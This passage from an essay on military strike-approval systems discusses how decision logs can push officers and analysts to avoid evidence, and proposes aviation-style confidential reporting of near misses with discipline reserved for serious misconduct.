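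The case suggests that fuller records alone will not spread the blame. Investigators had good evidence about both the driver and the company, but only the driver went to court. It is easier to prosecute one person for looking away from the road than many people for a series of engineering decisions.

### Avoiding the evidence

A log can also give approvers a reason not to look at evidence. In the full record for 10:42, an analyst's comment that the yard's use may have changed was in a tab the officer never opened. If the officer had opened it and approved anyway, the log would have proved that the officer knew of the doubt. Having left it unopened, the officer can at least claim not to have seen it. An officer who realizes this will read less as the interaction trace gets better.

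People avoid knowledge that would oblige them to behave better, even when nobody threatens to punish them. In an experiment that Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang published in 2007, students chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When they could see that taking $6 left another student with $1 instead of $5, about three-quarters took $5. In another version, they could click a button for free to learn what the other student would get, but 44 per cent never clicked. Irlenbusch cites similar findings that people avoid learning what will happen to their data if the answer might be uncomfortable.

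This evidence is indirect because the subjects were students dividing a few dollars, not officers approving strikes. Officers whose knowledge is recorded also have a legal motive to avoid information, which the students did not have. The law on wilful blindness discourages such avoidance, but it is hard to apply to an officer who left one tab unopened. No published study seems to have measured whether approvers open less when the system logs what they open. A headquarters could test this fairly easily by changing the logging notice for half of its officers in training.

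Analysts have a similar motive. An analyst who knows that written warnings are kept permanently may prefer to mention a doubt in person. If the warning then goes no further, it will look from the log as if nobody had any doubts.

### Could a fuller log protect the approver?

The most direct of the four main replies from supporters of logging is to record what was available as well as what the officer opened. If the log shows that the comment was one click away, not opening it is a weak excuse, so the officer has little reason to avoid it. But this gives the staff who prepare the folder an incentive to put everything in it. If they attach sixty documents, they protect themselves and make the officer responsible for all sixty. A reviewer should therefore treat a warning buried in attachment 43 as a failure by whoever buried it. A better display would put serious doubts on the first screen,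 where the officer cannot avoid seeing them.

Recording refusals and objections helps the officer who asked for newer imagery and didn't get it. It also encourages defensive writing, because an officer can add "subject to confirmation that imagery is current" to every approval and have an excuse without checking anything. One remedy is to hold the strike automatically when an officer records a doubt about the imagery, until somebody answers it. Officers would then have a reason to raise only doubts they actually had, although a headquarters in a hurry would also have a reason to discourage them from raising any.

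The log could also name the people who built the display and supplied its data, including who loaded the old picture, who lowered the threshold, and who approved a screen that hid comments in the third tab. This would address the problem of the missing gauge, provided that the log covers decisions made months earlier in offices far from the operations centre. The Uber case suggests that naming these people won't be enough. Reviewers also need instructions to investigate them, and legal power over a supplier whose engineers are outside military discipline. Otherwise the disciplinary board will question the officer and ignore the other people named in the log.

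Giving approvers their own copy would help most when the organisation loses or alters the original. For secret strikes, the copy would have to stay in a secure archive outside the officer's chain of command, and the officer would hold only a receipt for it. An officer who studies the record before being interviewed can fit their account to it, as critics of police body cameras have long complained. To guard against this, investigators can take a first statement from memory before showing the officer the record. They should not treat every difference between the two as a lie, because people can sincerely misremember, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did when they remembered a descent that never happened.

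### Reporting without punishment

Aviation instead promises people that some of what they report will not be used to punish them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance and their chart allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn everyone else.

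NASA has run such a system since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others report errors and near misses, and NASA removes the names before sharing the reports. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days and has not broken the rules in the past five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Even when a pilot has reported a violation, the FAA can still act on evidence it obtains elsewhere, such as a radar recording.

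An equivalent for approvers would uncover problems that logs record but nobody notices. Suppose an officer nearly approves a strike because the archive displayed "no results" for a hidden picture. Nothing happens, so nobody opens the log. If the officer can report this safely, headquarters can correct the message before somebody else relies on it. The incident repositories proposed in the 2026 bills in Congress would be more useful if they covered near misses like this as well as disasters.

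The comparison with pilots has limits. A pilot usually shares the passengers' danger, while an approver can make a fatal mistake without being at risk. Officers also can't report errors they never discover, and many wrongful strikes look like successes from the operations centre. States have a duty to investigate suspected war crimes, so no armed force can promise immunity for everything an officer admits.

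Supporters of individual discipline also argue, fairly, that the families of the people at the market may reasonably regard a confidential report and a redesigned screen as no answer. Discipline is needed for an officer who switches off warnings, or who approves everything unread despite having time to read it. But disciplining people for every honest mistake gives officers good reason to keep quiet and analysts to write nothing down.

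The most defensible arrangement treats cases according to their outcome and the approver's conduct. Near misses and promptly reported slips would go unpunished. Every death would be investigated using the log, but not the approver's confidential report, and discipline would then require something worse than an ordinary slip. European aviation law similarly protects people who report incidents, except in cases of wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

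Protection for officers who report a problem should not extend to the headquarters that receives the report. If six officers warn in April that the archive displays misleading messages, and a strike in May follows another misleading message, the dated warnings are strong evidence against whoever failed to repair the archive.
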